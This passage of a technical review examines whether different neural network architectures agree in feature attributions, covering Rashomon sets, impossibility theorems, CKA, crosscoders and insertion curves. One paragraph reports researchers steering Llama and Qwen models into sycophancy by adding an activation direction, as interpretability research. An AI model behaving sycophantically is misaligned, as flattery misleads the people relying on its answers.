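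They used Grad-CAM, LIME and pixel masking. Pixel masking blacks out a square around each pixel in turn and measures how much the predicted rating drops, then averages the results for squares 3, 17 and 65 pixels wide.

| Method | Correlation, same network with different heads | Correlation, different networks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Grad-CAM | 0.78 to 0.99 | Moderate |
| LIME | 0.76 to 0.88 | Low |
| Pixel masking | Not measured | Near zero, except 0.35 for VGG-16 and VGG-19 |

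The scores for the same network are probably higher than they would be if the networks were fully retrained. Freezing a network fixes its feature maps, so the ten heads can differ only in how they use them. Re Depaolini and Hasson, who make this point themselves, froze the networks because they had fewer than 1,000 training images per split, too few to retrain all the layers. The contrast in the table therefore exaggerates the effect of architecture, since each network also keeps the features it happened to learn in pretraining.

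Noise from the heads probably does not explain the low scores between networks, at least for Grad-CAM and LIME, because the researchers averaged each network's ten maps before comparing networks, which removes much of that noise. Pixel masking is so slow that they used only one head per network, and they had no within-network score for it. A correlation near zero for pixel masking could therefore mean that the networks use different parts of the image or that the maps are too noisy to compare.

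The moderate Grad-CAM scores are also hard to interpret. The VGG maps have 14 by 14 cells and the others 7 by 7, which may lower agreement, while smooth maps that all tend to highlight the centre may raise it. Comparing maps of different images would have shown how much agreement comes from that tendency. LIME avoids the difference in grid size because its patches come from the image itself, and it gave less agreement than Grad-CAM. However, LIME's linear models explained only about 44% to 60% of the variation in the networks' predictions, so its maps omit much of what the networks do.

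A test that did not use attributions also gave evidence of a real difference between the VGG networks and the others. People's ratings of authenticity and image quality had a correlation of 0.84, so a network could predict authenticity fairly well by judging quality alone. Re Depaolini and Hasson removed the part of each prediction that quality could explain. The remaining correlation with authenticity was 0.15 to 0.24 for the other four networks but only 0.01 for VGG-16 and 0.03 for VGG-19. Yet VGG-19 had predicted authenticity better than EfficientNetB3 before this step (0.56 against 0.50). The test result agrees with the attributions, since the VGG networks' Grad-CAM maps also differed from those of the other networks.

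The study is a limited test of whether models that make similar predictions also produce similar heat maps. The networks had broadly similar accuracy, but the researchers did not select images that two networks rated the same. Averaging the predictions of all 60 models raised the correlation with people's ratings to 0.73, from 0.64 for the best single architecture, and the gain would have been much smaller if the networks had made the same predictions. Some of the differences between heat maps could therefore come from differences in the predicted ratings. All six networks are CNNs, so the results do not directly apply to transformers.

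Agreement varied a lot from image to image. For some images, even pixel masking gave correlations above 0.5 between networks. The consistency of a network's own maps was not significantly related to how accurately it rated the image.

### Driving scenes

Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, trained boosted trees and graph neural networks, which pass information between connected objects, to predict a car's actions from the positions and movements of objects around it. They kept the models that performed within 5% of the best of their type, which left 100 tree models and 32 graph networks. They then ranked about 40 features by SHAP value and used Kendall's W to measure how closely the rankings agreed within each type.

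The average W was 0.32 for the tree models and 0.07 for the graph networks, equivalent to average Spearman correlations of about 0.31 and 0.04. Spieker and colleagues report no score comparing the two types, so the study does not measure the effect of architecture. Such a score could reveal little, because even if the two types relied on the same features on average, the expected correlation between one tree model and one graph network would be only $\sqrt{0.31 \times 0.04} \approx 0.11$.

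Excluding incorrect predictions raised W to 0.40 for the trees and 0.14 for the graph networks. The graph networks' increase may come only from having fewer networks per scene, which raises the chance level of W. Random rankings would score 0.14 with seven correct networks, and W is always 1 when only one is correct, which matches the highest score for any scene.

Spieker and colleagues were reassured that agreement about the most important features was higher, with a kappa of 0.6 to 0.9. Kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, but the version they cite assumes that a feature is equally likely to be in or out of the top $k$. If $k$ is small, almost all features are out, and two models mostly agree about that. For random rankings of $d$ features, this kappa averages

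$$\left(1 - \frac{2k}{d}\right)^2$$

With 42 features, the score expected by chance is 0.91 for the top feature and 0.58 for the top five, so scores of 0.6 to 0.9 are compatible with little or no real agreement. The chance score falls to almost zero for the top 20, which may also explain much of the decline in the graph networks' scores as $k$ rose. The tree models' scores held up better at larger $k$, which is more convincing evidence of agreement.

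### Language models

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) report a much higher score in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, an average Pearson correlation of 0.93 between language models' "attribution vectors". They gave the models a person's answers to 20 personality statements and asked them to predict the same person's answers to nine other questionnaires.

These vectors come from the reasoning the models wrote before answering, not from an attribution method. Liu and colleagues asked other language models to read this reasoning and list which of the 20 statements it relied on for each answer, then converted the lists into 20 numbers. The score therefore measures how similar the written justifications seem to a reader. A model's text may leave out things that influenced its answer or mention things that did not.

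The readers may also have made the vectors more alike, because a language model asked which statements matter for predicting anxiety can guess "You have frequent mood swings" without reading the text closely. The published comparison also covers every combination of writer and reader, so the average appears to include pairs that don't compare two models' predictions, because both readers annotated the same model's reasoning.

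Liu and colleagues also compared the vectors with the weights of a regression trained on people's real answers. The correlation was only 0.21 for individual statements, but 0.98 when the statements were grouped by the five personality factors. The language models may therefore agree on the right factor without identifying the most useful statements within it. But the regression weights are an imperfect standard, because statements about the same factor carry similar information, so training can divide the weight among them in many ways.

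Computed attributions have scored lower in at least one setting. The fine-tuned language models that check building rules, discussed earlier, had average cosine similarities of only 0.29 to 0.45. The tasks and measures differ, so these scores are not directly comparable with 0.93, but they are a reason not to use 0.93 as evidence about token attributions.

### Reporting only what all good models agree on

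One response to disagreement is to keep only the conclusions that every good model supports. Laberge and colleagues start with a type of model $\mathcal{H}$ and define its Rashomon set as all models whose error $\hat{L}(h)$ on the data is at most $\epsilon$:

$$\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{H}, \epsilon) = \{h \in \mathcal{H} : \hat{L}(h) \le \epsilon\}$$

For a given input, one method keeps only the features whose attribution has the same sign in every model in a set. It then ranks one feature as more important than another only if this holds in every model. The result is a partial order, in which some pairs of features have no ranking.

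For the film review, models A and B agree on the sign of every word and rank 11 of the 15 word pairs the same way. The partial order puts *gripping* first, *slow* and *but* together below it, and *film*, *the* and *is* at the bottom. Adding model C removes *slow* from the order, because C gives it the opposite sign.

Laberge and colleagues illustrate the advantage of their partial order over averaging with five small neural networks trained on artificial data. Two of the features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, have the same role in the true function and the same value in the input being explained. Four of the networks rank $x_2$ higher, so its average attribution is also higher (4.65 against 3.90). The exception is the second most accurate of the five. The partial order leaves $x_1$ and $x_2$ unranked, places both above $x_3$, and drops $x_4$, an irrelevant feature whose attribution varies in sign between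 networks.

For some types of model, it is possible to check the whole Rashomon set without training thousands of models. In a linear regression with uncorrelated features and squared error, the attribution of a feature ranges over

$$(x_j - \bar{x}_j)\left(\hat{w}_j \pm \frac{\sqrt{\epsilon - \hat{L}_{\min}}}{\sigma_j}\right)$$

where $\hat{w}_j$ is the best-fitting weight, $\hat{L}_{\min}$ the lowest possible error, and $\bar{x}_j$ and $\sigma_j$ the feature's average and standard deviation. If the best weight is 3, the standard deviation is 2 and the allowed extra error is 4, the weight can be anywhere from 2 to 4, and all good models agree on its sign. If the allowed extra error is 64, the range is −1 to 7 and the agreement is gone. This is a special case of a formula that Laberge and colleagues derive for additive regression models. Correlated features widen the range, since one weight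 can rise while another falls with little effect on accuracy.

Laberge and colleagues applied their method to models they had trained to imitate COMPAS risk scores. They compared a 22-year-old Black man with no prior convictions, whose COMPAS score was 6, and a 54-year-old white man with three prior convictions, whose score was 3. In the best-fitting model, race helped explain the younger man's higher score. But among models with at most 2% more error, the attribution to race had the opposite sign in some, while age had a positive attribution and ranked first in all of them. The researchers caution against drawing conclusions about COMPAS itself, which uses 137 factors compared with their models' seven.

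The method keeps a statement only if it holds for every model in the set. A larger $\epsilon$ admits more models and leaves fewer statements, so the analyst must choose how much accuracy to give up. Laberge and colleagues recommend plotting the number of surviving statements against $\epsilon$ and choosing a value where a small change has little effect on that number. Any ordering in the resulting partial order also holds in the average over models from the set.

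Each of their Rashomon sets contains only one type of model. To compare two architectures, an analyst could build a partial order for each and keep the statements common to both. Nobody can search the whole set in the same way for deep networks, so the analyst would have to rely on a sample of trained models, and a statement that holds for every model in the sample might fail for another.

### Averaging agreement into a reliability score

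Thackshanaramana proposes a simpler response, which is to give each input a score for how well the available models agree. For $k$ models that give the input the same label,

$$R(x) = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j} \rho_{ij}(x)$$

where $\rho_{ij}(x)$ is the Spearman correlation between the attributions of models $i$ and $j$. Thackshanaramana recommends reporting an explanation with confidence if $R$ is above 0.7, calling it tentative between 0.5 and 0.7, and not treating any single explanation as definitive below 0.5.

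To test the score, Thackshanaramana calculated it from four models and checked whether the fifth agreed with them. The fifth model agreed on 89.2% of inputs with a score above 0.7 and 34.1% of those below 0.5, but Thackshanaramana does not define agreement for this test. The thresholds also come from the same data as the test, as Thackshanaramana acknowledges, so they may work less well elsewhere.

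Thackshanaramana also uses this result to answer the objection that different types of model may simply capture complementary aspects of the data, arguing that disagreement would then not be concentrated on particular inputs. But complementary models could also disagree more on some inputs than on others. In the education example, the two models' attributions differ most for applicants far from average on both features, and are identical for applicants who are average on either.

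A more practical problem is that the score depends on which models the analyst includes. Four of the five models here are tree ensembles, so six of the ten pairs compare one tree ensemble with another. If those pairs all had a correlation of 0.95 and logistic regression had a correlation of 0.4 with every tree ensemble, $R$ would be 0.73 and the explanation would pass as reliable, even though attributions differed between the two types of model. Adding a fifth tree ensemble with the same correlations would raise $R$ to 0.77. Averaging within each pair of model types and reporting the lowest average would prevent the most numerous type from dominating the score.

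## What agreement shows about shared internal reasoning

Different types of model often disagree about which features matter, so when two architectures do agree, it is tempting to conclude that they reason alike. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The two models' attributions match.
2. Therefore the models respond to the inputs alike, including when the inputs change.
3. Therefore the models compute their answers alike.

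Agreement between attributions does not by itself show that two models share internal reasoning. Two models can have equal attributions but respond differently when a feature is missing, and even networks that give the same output for every possible input can work differently inside.

### From matching attributions to matching behaviour

As an example, three models score a photograph for "bird" from two features, a beak and a wing, each either present (1) or absent (0). The AND model outputs 1 only if both are present, the OR model outputs 1 if at least one is present, and the third model outputs the average of the two features. We explain each model's output for the input (1, 1) relative to the reference input (0, 0). All three models output 1 for the input and 0 for the reference.

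As in the film review, the Shapley value of the beak averages what it adds when it comes first and when it comes second.

| Model | Beak adds, coming first | Beak adds, coming second | Shapley value | Output without the beak |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AND | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The wing has the same role as the beak, so all three attribution vectors are (0.5, 0.5). Cosine similarity is 1, Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 and top-2 overlap is 1. Rank and Pearson correlations are undefined because the two features tie. Adding a third feature that no model uses changes the vectors to (0.5, 0.5, 0) and makes both correlations 1. Yet covering the beak makes the AND model reject the bird and leaves the OR model's score unchanged.

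Integrated gradients has the same problem. It needs outputs for values between 0 and 1, and the simplest smooth versions of the three models are $x_1x_2$, $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ and $(x_1 + x_2)/2$. On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both features equal $\alpha$, so the beak's attributions are

$$\int_0^1 \alpha\, d\alpha = \int_0^1 (1 - \alpha)\, d\alpha = \int_0^1 \tfrac{1}{2}\, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

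The choice of smooth version matters. The function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ also matches AND when both features are 0 or 1, but it has no gradient where the features are equal, and they are equal along this whole path. Sundararajan and colleagues explain the same function at the input (1, 3), where integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the smaller feature, while Shapley values split it equally. The researchers consider a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

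The attributions hide the interaction between the features, $f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$, where $f$ is the model's output. The interaction is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for the average. Shapley values divide it equally between the features and add each half to what the feature contributes alone. The beak's value is therefore 0 + ½ = ½ in the AND model and 1 − ½ = ½ in the OR model. Attributions lose more information when there are more features. For a six-word review, Shapley values reduce the model's 64 outputs, one for each subset of the words, to six numbers. Jiang and colleagues found that real image networks also differ in how much they need several parts of an object together.

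Two networks with matching heat maps can also rely on different properties of the same region. *Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026), a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, points out that a highlighted T-wave could mean the network is using the wave's height, its shape or the length of the QT interval, which ends with the T-wave. One network could use the height and another the QT interval, and both maps would highlight the same part of the trace.

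### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques et al., 2022) proves a more general result about attribution methods that are complete and linear. When there are several reference inputs, completeness uses the model's average output over them as the baseline. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

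The theorems concern whether one can tell from the attributions for one input how the output responds to a small change in one feature. Three models with a single feature $x$ illustrate the difficulty. The input is 1 and the reference is 0, so completeness alone requires the attribution to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0.

| Model | Output for $x \le 0.8$ | Output for $x > 0.8$ | Attribution at $x = 1$ | Output at $x = 1.1$ |
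|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| $f$ | $x$ | $x$ | 1 | 1.1 |
| $g$ | $1.5x$ | $2 - x$ | 1 | 0.9 |
| $h$ | $2.25x - 1$ | $x$ | 2 | 1.1 |

Models $f$ and $g$ have the same attribution, but a small increase in $x$ raises the output of $f$ and lowers that of $g$. Models $f$ and $h$ behave identically near the input, but their attributions differ because their outputs differ at the reference.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is always possible under two conditions. For any attribution and any behaviour near the input, some model has both. Suppose an analyst uses only the attributions for that input to test whether a model has a certain behaviour. Sensitivity is the probability that the test detects the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the probability that it correctly reports its absence, each taken for the least favourable model. Then

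$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so the test is no better than guessing.

One condition is that the feature can vary around its current value and the reference includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest. The other is that the model class is rich enough to combine any local behaviour with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition, but linear models do not, and attributions reveal a linear model's behaviour exactly.

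The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not show that trained networks with matching attributions usually behave differently. But errors can also be common in the average case, as in this example adapted from the paper. Let $f(x) = ax^2 - x$, draw $a$ from a standard normal distribution, and let the reference be 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability. At $x = 1$, the attribution is $0.36a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. These have opposite signs when $a$ is between 0.5 and 2.78, which happens in 31% of draws.

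Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ten trained networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tried to infer from the attributions whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, perhaps because those networks were simpler, but no method did well on images.

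Matching attributions for a CNN and a transformer at one input give little reason to expect the two models to respond alike when that input changes. Changing the input and comparing the outputs is more reliable, but it can require many model evaluations. Suppose the analyst wants to know whether small changes to ten pixels, such as those of a watermark, affect a model's output. For models whose output cannot change too abruptly, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, without false alarms.

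### When agreement is better evidence

Agreement is more informative when it holds across many varied inputs. If the photograph shows only the beak, the input is (1, 0), and the Shapley values are (0, 0) for AND, (1, 0) for OR and (0.5, 0) for the average. A second attribution method can also help distinguish the models. At (1, 1), where the Shapley values are the same for all three models, the plain gradients of the smooth versions are (1, 1), (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5).

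Two common practices can hide these differences. The first, used in many studies, is to compare attributions only when the models predict the same class. With a cut-off of 0.5, AND and OR disagree about (1, 0) and (0, 1), so this excludes exactly the inputs that distinguish them. The second is to use a similarity measure that ignores scale. The cosine similarity between the attributions for OR and the average is 1 for every input with at least one feature present, even though the average model's score is half of OR's when one feature is missing.

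In principle, agreement can establish that two models behave alike. Suppose models $A$ and $B$ have exactly equal attributions for every input $x$, under a complete method with the same reference $x'$ and no rescaling. Adding up the attributions gives

$$A(x) - A(x') = B(x) - B(x')$$

so the outputs differ by at most a constant. But nobody can check every input, and somebody who could would learn as much by comparing the outputs directly. On a limited sample, the attributions do add something, because Shapley values also depend on the outputs for versions of each input with features missing. Close agreement on a varied sample therefore excludes some models that merely match on the original inputs.

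Attributions can also establish that two models both depend on a feature. Integrated gradients gives zero attribution to any feature that has no effect on the function, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call Sensitivity(b). A non-zero attribution, computed exactly, therefore proves that the output depends on the feature for some inputs. If a metal token in an X-ray has such an attribution in two pneumonia detectors, both depend on it, although it may affect one only slightly and be decisive for the other. The conditional version of SHAP, which fills in missing features according to their correlation with the known ones, does not prove this, because it can give large attributions to features that have no effect on the output.

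A zero attribution does not prove that a model ignores a feature. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is present. If the input has both features and the reference has neither, both Shapley values are 0, yet removing either feature changes the output from 0 to 1.

### From matching behaviour to matching computation

If two networks give the same output for every input, a method with implementation invariance must give them identical attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that attributions should not depend on implementation details, such as which of several sets of weights that compute the same function training happens to reach.

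Gradients, integrated gradients and exact SHAP values depend only on the function a network computes, so they cannot distinguish between different mechanisms that compute the same function. For example, one network might determine whether a row of lamps has an odd number switched on by counting the lit ones. Another might keep a single yes-or-no state and reverse it at each lit lamp. The two networks always give the same answer, so their SHAP values are identical. Testing more inputs or using a better similarity measure would not reveal the difference.

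Even a very simple network can compute one function in many ways. A two-layer linear network multiplies its input by a matrix $W_1$ to get its hidden activations, and multiplies those by $W_2$ to get its output. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, use the fact that for any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$(W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1) = W_2 W_1$$

The hidden activations change, but the output does not. Suppose the first network keeps $x_1$ and $x_2$ in separate hidden units and adds them at the end. Choosing

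$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

gives a second network that already holds $x_1 + x_2$ in one hidden unit and ignores the other. Both networks output $x_1 + x_2$ for every input.

Networks with ReLU units can also be changed internally while computing exactly the same function. Braun and colleagues list several ways to do this, such as duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies, or adding units with no outgoing weights. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, they also rearranged the hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants. This kept the predicted class of every training image but, unlike the other changes, did not preserve the exact outputs.

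Many of these changes, such as duplicating units or rotating activations, seem only to encode the same reasoning differently, though the two ways of checking the lamps seem to differ in more than encoding. Training may also favour some solutions over others. Braun and colleagues prove that in two-layer linear networks, the solutions least affected by random noise in the weights all have the same pattern of similarities between inputs in the hidden layer. If training favours such robust solutions, two networks with the same function may well have similar internals. Evidence for that would come from studying training or the networks themselves, since the attributions would match whether or not the internals were similar.

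Attribution methods without implementation invariance can react to internal differences, including trivial ones. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two networks:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

The two networks differ only in whether they subtract the 1 after or before the first ReLU, and their outputs are always equal. At the input (3, 1), with the reference (0, 0), integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first and (2, −1) for the second, because the unit that receives $x_1$ rises by 3 in the first network and by 2 in the second. Layer-wise relevance propagation also gives different attributions for the two networks. The cosine similarity between the two DeepLIFT vectors is still 0.99, but the gap between them does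 not reflect any interesting difference in reasoning.

Attention weights are even less constrained by the function a model computes. Jain and Wallace moved a classifier's attention from *waste* to *was* without changing its score.

### What disagreement proves

Implementation invariance is more useful when two models' attributions differ than when they agree, because a difference means the models' functions must differ on at least one input. This inference requires matched features, outputs and reference inputs. The attributions must also be exact or, for sampled SHAP values, differ by more than the sampling noise.

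The functions may differ in their scores but not their labels, or only on inputs that never occur in the data. Models $f$ and $h$ above agree on every input over 0.8, so if all real inputs are in that range, nobody could tell the two apart in use.

Networks can be equally accurate without computing the same function. Arends and colleagues trained ten copies of a CNN for each of nine heart diagnoses, changing only the initial weights, and applied twelve attribution methods to them. All the networks were good at distinguishing patients with the diagnosis from those without it, but the average correlation between copies' attributions was only 0.52. They cite implementation invariance as a reason to expect similar attributions and suggest that the copies probably had different internal representations.

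Implementation invariance applies only to networks that give equal outputs for every input, and high accuracy does not establish that. Integrated gradients and plain gradients depend only on the function a network computes, so different internal representations alone cannot explain why these attributions varied between copies. The copies must also have computed different functions. The low correlations may therefore come from real differences between the networks that the accuracy scores did not reflect. High correlations also need careful interpretation. SmoothGrad was the most consistent method, scoring 0.82 between copies, but its maps still correlated somewhat with the originals after the researchers had randomised all the weights.

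Different functions do not imply different kinds of reasoning either. A model that computes $2x_1 + x_2$ and one that computes $x_1 + 2x_2$ rank two equal features in opposite orders, but both just multiply and add. Disagreement is more useful for refuting a specific claim about shared evidence, such as the claim that two pneumonia detectors both rely heavily on the metal token. That claim is probably false if the token's attribution is large in one detector and close to zero in the other, across many X-rays and several unrelated methods.

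### Measures of internal activations

Because attributions from invariant methods cannot reveal how a network computes its function, some researchers compare the internal activations directly. A popular measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). The analyst runs $n$ inputs through both networks and records the activations of one layer in each. The matrix $X$ holds the first network's activations, with one row per input and one column per unit, and $Y$ holds the second network's. After subtracting each column's average,

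$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F\, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 when both layers arrange the inputs in the same pattern of similarities, and it works for layers of different widths. It ignores rotations and overall scale.

CKA responds to internal differences that attributions miss. The two linear networks that compute $x_1 + x_2$ have a CKA of 0.80 over the four binary inputs. But CKA can miss differences in function. A network that holds $x_1$ and $x_2$ in separate hidden units and outputs $x_1 - x_2$ has the same hidden activations as the network that adds them at the output, so their CKA is 1.

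*Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge*, a 2026 conference paper, compares small transformers, LSTMs and GRUs (a simpler relative of the LSTM) on five artificial tasks, with eight random seeds. CKA between architectures stayed moderate even when all the models performed near chance. The networks cannot have shared a correct solution then, so the alignment may come from shared shortcuts or from the structure of the data. On a task with nested brackets, a normalised similarity index was 0.90 between the two recurrent types but 0.55 to 0.68 between them and the transformer. The recurrent networks learned the tasks much better, so this gap may partly reflect the transformer's failure to learn rather than a different solution.

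Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found a similar problem in larger models. They studied 16 transformer language models from eight families on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. For the 14 smaller models, average CKA was higher on hard questions, which at most four models answered correctly (0.897), than on easy ones, which at least ten did (0.830). Mathematics showed the opposite pattern, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. They suggest that arithmetic has few correct procedures, so successful models have to resemble each other, but they did not test this.

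Pairs of models also had a higher CKA on questions they answered differently (0.951) than on those they answered the same way (0.906). This comparison is less reliable because the number of questions in each group varied, and CKA tends to rise when there are few inputs relative to the number of units. In a separate comparison over all the questions, untrained models had a CKA of 0.864 and trained models 0.612. Much of the similarity between language models may therefore come from their shared transformer design.

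Usama and Chang then tested whether the models used the information they shared. A simple classifier trained to predict from one model's activations whether its answer was correct was 66% accurate on another model. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been 62.9% accurate. Removing this information from the activations changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers. The test assumes that the information lies along a few linear directions, so the models could have used it in another form. Still, similar activations are weak evidence of similar reasoning if the models' answers hardly depend on what the activations share.

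Like similarity scores for attributions, CKA needs a reference level. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) re-examines the idea that different networks converge on a common representation of reality. It finds that wide layers and searching many pairs of layers for the best match both inflate similarity scores. Correcting for both removed most of the apparent convergence in overall structure, but agreement about which inputs are close neighbours remained.

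How similar two architectures appear also depends on the measure. *Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four measures separated 35 image models into families such as CNNs and vision transformers. The gap between average similarity within families and average similarity between them was 3.95 standard deviations for representational similarity analysis, which compares the distances between inputs, but only 2.02 for linear predictivity, which allows any linear mapping from one network's activations to the other's. A more permissive measure makes different architectures look more alike. However, a measure that separates families better is not always more accurate, since two families may really have learned similar representations.

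### Looking for shared internal features

Crosscoders offer a more detailed comparison than a single similarity score. A crosscoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct two models' activations from one list of internal features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features are patterns inside the models, such as a direction in the activations that corresponds to flattery, and should not be confused with the input features that receive attributions. For model $m$, the reconstruction is

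$$\hat{x}^m = \sum_i f_i(x)\, W_i^m$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the strength of internal feature $i$, which is the same for both models, and $W_i^m$ is its direction in model $m$. A feature counts as shared if its directions have similar lengths in both models, and as exclusive to one model if its direction in the other is close to zero.

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compared an ordinary five-layer language model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. A standard crosscoder labelled many features as shared even though their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero, so the researchers modified it to force some shared features to have the same direction in both models. With the modified crosscoder, 18,940 features were shared by the length criterion, 3,226 were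 exclusive to the ordinary model and 910 were exclusive to the mixture of experts.

They concluded that the standard crosscoder overestimates shared structure, but near-zero cosines are weak evidence for this. The two models were trained separately, so their hidden units have no common order or orientation, and a shared feature could easily point in unrelated directions in the two models. The counts are therefore at best a rough guide to how much the models share.

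Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, give a different reason to distrust such counts. Standard crosscoders favour shared features, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models reduces the training error more. Their version reserves some features for each model. On artificial data, it found more of the features that were truly exclusive to one model, but it usually also mislabelled more of the others as exclusive. The researchers also set the number of reserved features in advance, so that number cannot be used to estimate how different two models are.

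Their best evidence for shared features came from an intervention. They found a direction that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sycophantic when they added it to the model's activations. They then used the crosscoder's shared features to translate this direction into the activations of Qwen3-8B, which comes from a different developer. Adding the translated direction made Qwen sycophantic in a very similar way. Both models are transformers, and a similar effect on the output does not show that they produce sycophancy through the same steps. But the intervention does show that the translated direction affects Qwen's behaviour, which neither matching attributions nor a high CKA could establish.

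## Testing one model on the features another relies on

The experiment on Llama and Qwen looked for shared features by changing a model's activations and observing its output. Cross-testing changes the input instead. The analyst shows model 2 only the parts of an input that model 1's attributions mark as important, and tests whether model 2 still recognises the input.

Testing one model on the features another relies on can reveal agreement that similarity scores miss. Suppose one network's heat map highlights a hummingbird's bill and another's highlights its throat. The maps don't overlap, so their similarity scores are low. But if each network also recognises the bird from the other's region, then either region is enough for both networks, and the maps differ only in which one they highlight.

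### Insertion and deletion curves

The analyst starts with a heavily blurred copy of the picture and restores the original pixels in the order of model 1's heat map, most important first. At each step, the analyst records model 2's confidence in the class. Plotting this confidence against the share of pixels restored gives an insertion curve, and the area under it is the insertion score. With $T$ equal steps, $x^{(t)}$ the picture after step $t$, and $f_c$ model 2's confidence in class $c$,

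$$s = \frac{1}{2T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[f_c(x^{(t)}) + f_c(x^{(t+1)})\right]$$

A deletion curve plots a model's confidence as the pixels of a full picture are blurred, starting with the most important. A low area under the curve means that the model lost confidence quickly.

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the insertion curve with an image of a hummingbird. They restored its pixels in the order given by one network's heat map and tested both VGG-19, an older CNN, and Swin-T, a transformer, on the resulting images.

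| Picture | Swin-T | VGG-19 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fully blurred | 1% | 1% |
| Most important pixels restored | 93% | 87% |
| More pixels restored | 99% | 96% |
| Last picture | 99% | 99% |

If the four pictures were evenly spaced from 0% to 100% restored, the areas would be 0.81 for Swin-T and 0.78 for VGG-19. Both networks can evidently recognise the bird from the same region.

Some models are more confident than others in general, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) warns that this makes their raw curves incomparable. Jiang and colleagues therefore rescale the score:

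$$\bar{s} = \frac{s - b}{t - b}$$

$t$ is model 2's average confidence on the original images, and $b$ is its average confidence on fully blurred ones. If $t$ is 60% and $b$ is 0%, a raw area of 0.48 becomes a score of 0.80. The score can exceed 1 because hiding part of an image sometimes makes a model more confident.

### Thirteen image networks

The study by Jiang and colleagues is still the main application of this method to CNNs and transformers. They compared 13 networks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, and added six variants of two of the networks. The heat maps came from iGOS++, which searches for small regions that raise the network's confidence when visible and lower it when hidden. These are the normalised insertion scores for four of the networks:

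| Tested network | VGG19's maps | ResNet50's maps | ConvNeXt-T's maps | Swin-T's maps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VGG19 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| ResNet50 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Swin-T | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

Jiang and colleagues plotted the networks so that those with similar scores were close together, and saw five groups: older CNNs, newer CNNs, versions of ConvNeXt, ordinary transformers, and distilled transformers. ConvNeXt is a CNN that borrows design choices from transformers. Distilled transformers learn partly by imitating a CNN, and this moved them closer to the CNNs.

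The scores are also asymmetric. Maps from older CNNs work fairly well for every network, but ConvNeXt's maps work poorly for older CNNs. For example, ConvNeXt-T scores 0.82 with VGG19's maps, while VGG19 scores only 0.65 with ConvNeXt-T's. Individual photographs show the same pattern. When a photograph of a spoonbill was masked using VGG19's map, all six networks shown were at least 80% confident. When one of a bakery was masked using Swin-T's map, Swin-T was 83% confident, but ConvNeXt-T was only 14% confident and VGG19 8%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that older CNNs use fewer features, probably a subset of those that newer networks use.

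Rank correlation, top-k overlap, Jensen-Shannon divergence and cosine similarity give the same value whichever model comes first, so they cannot detect when one model responds to the features another relies on but not the reverse. Kullback-Leibler divergence depends on the order, but it only compares how weight is distributed across two attribution maps, not how a model responds to a region.

Scores between retrained copies of the same network provide an upper reference level for scores between different networks. When Jiang and colleagues tested such copies on each other's maps, average scores ranged from 0.87 for Swin-T (standard deviation 0.05) to 0.96 for a distilled transformer. Swin-T's score of 0.82 with VGG19's maps is therefore close to its score with maps from its own copies.

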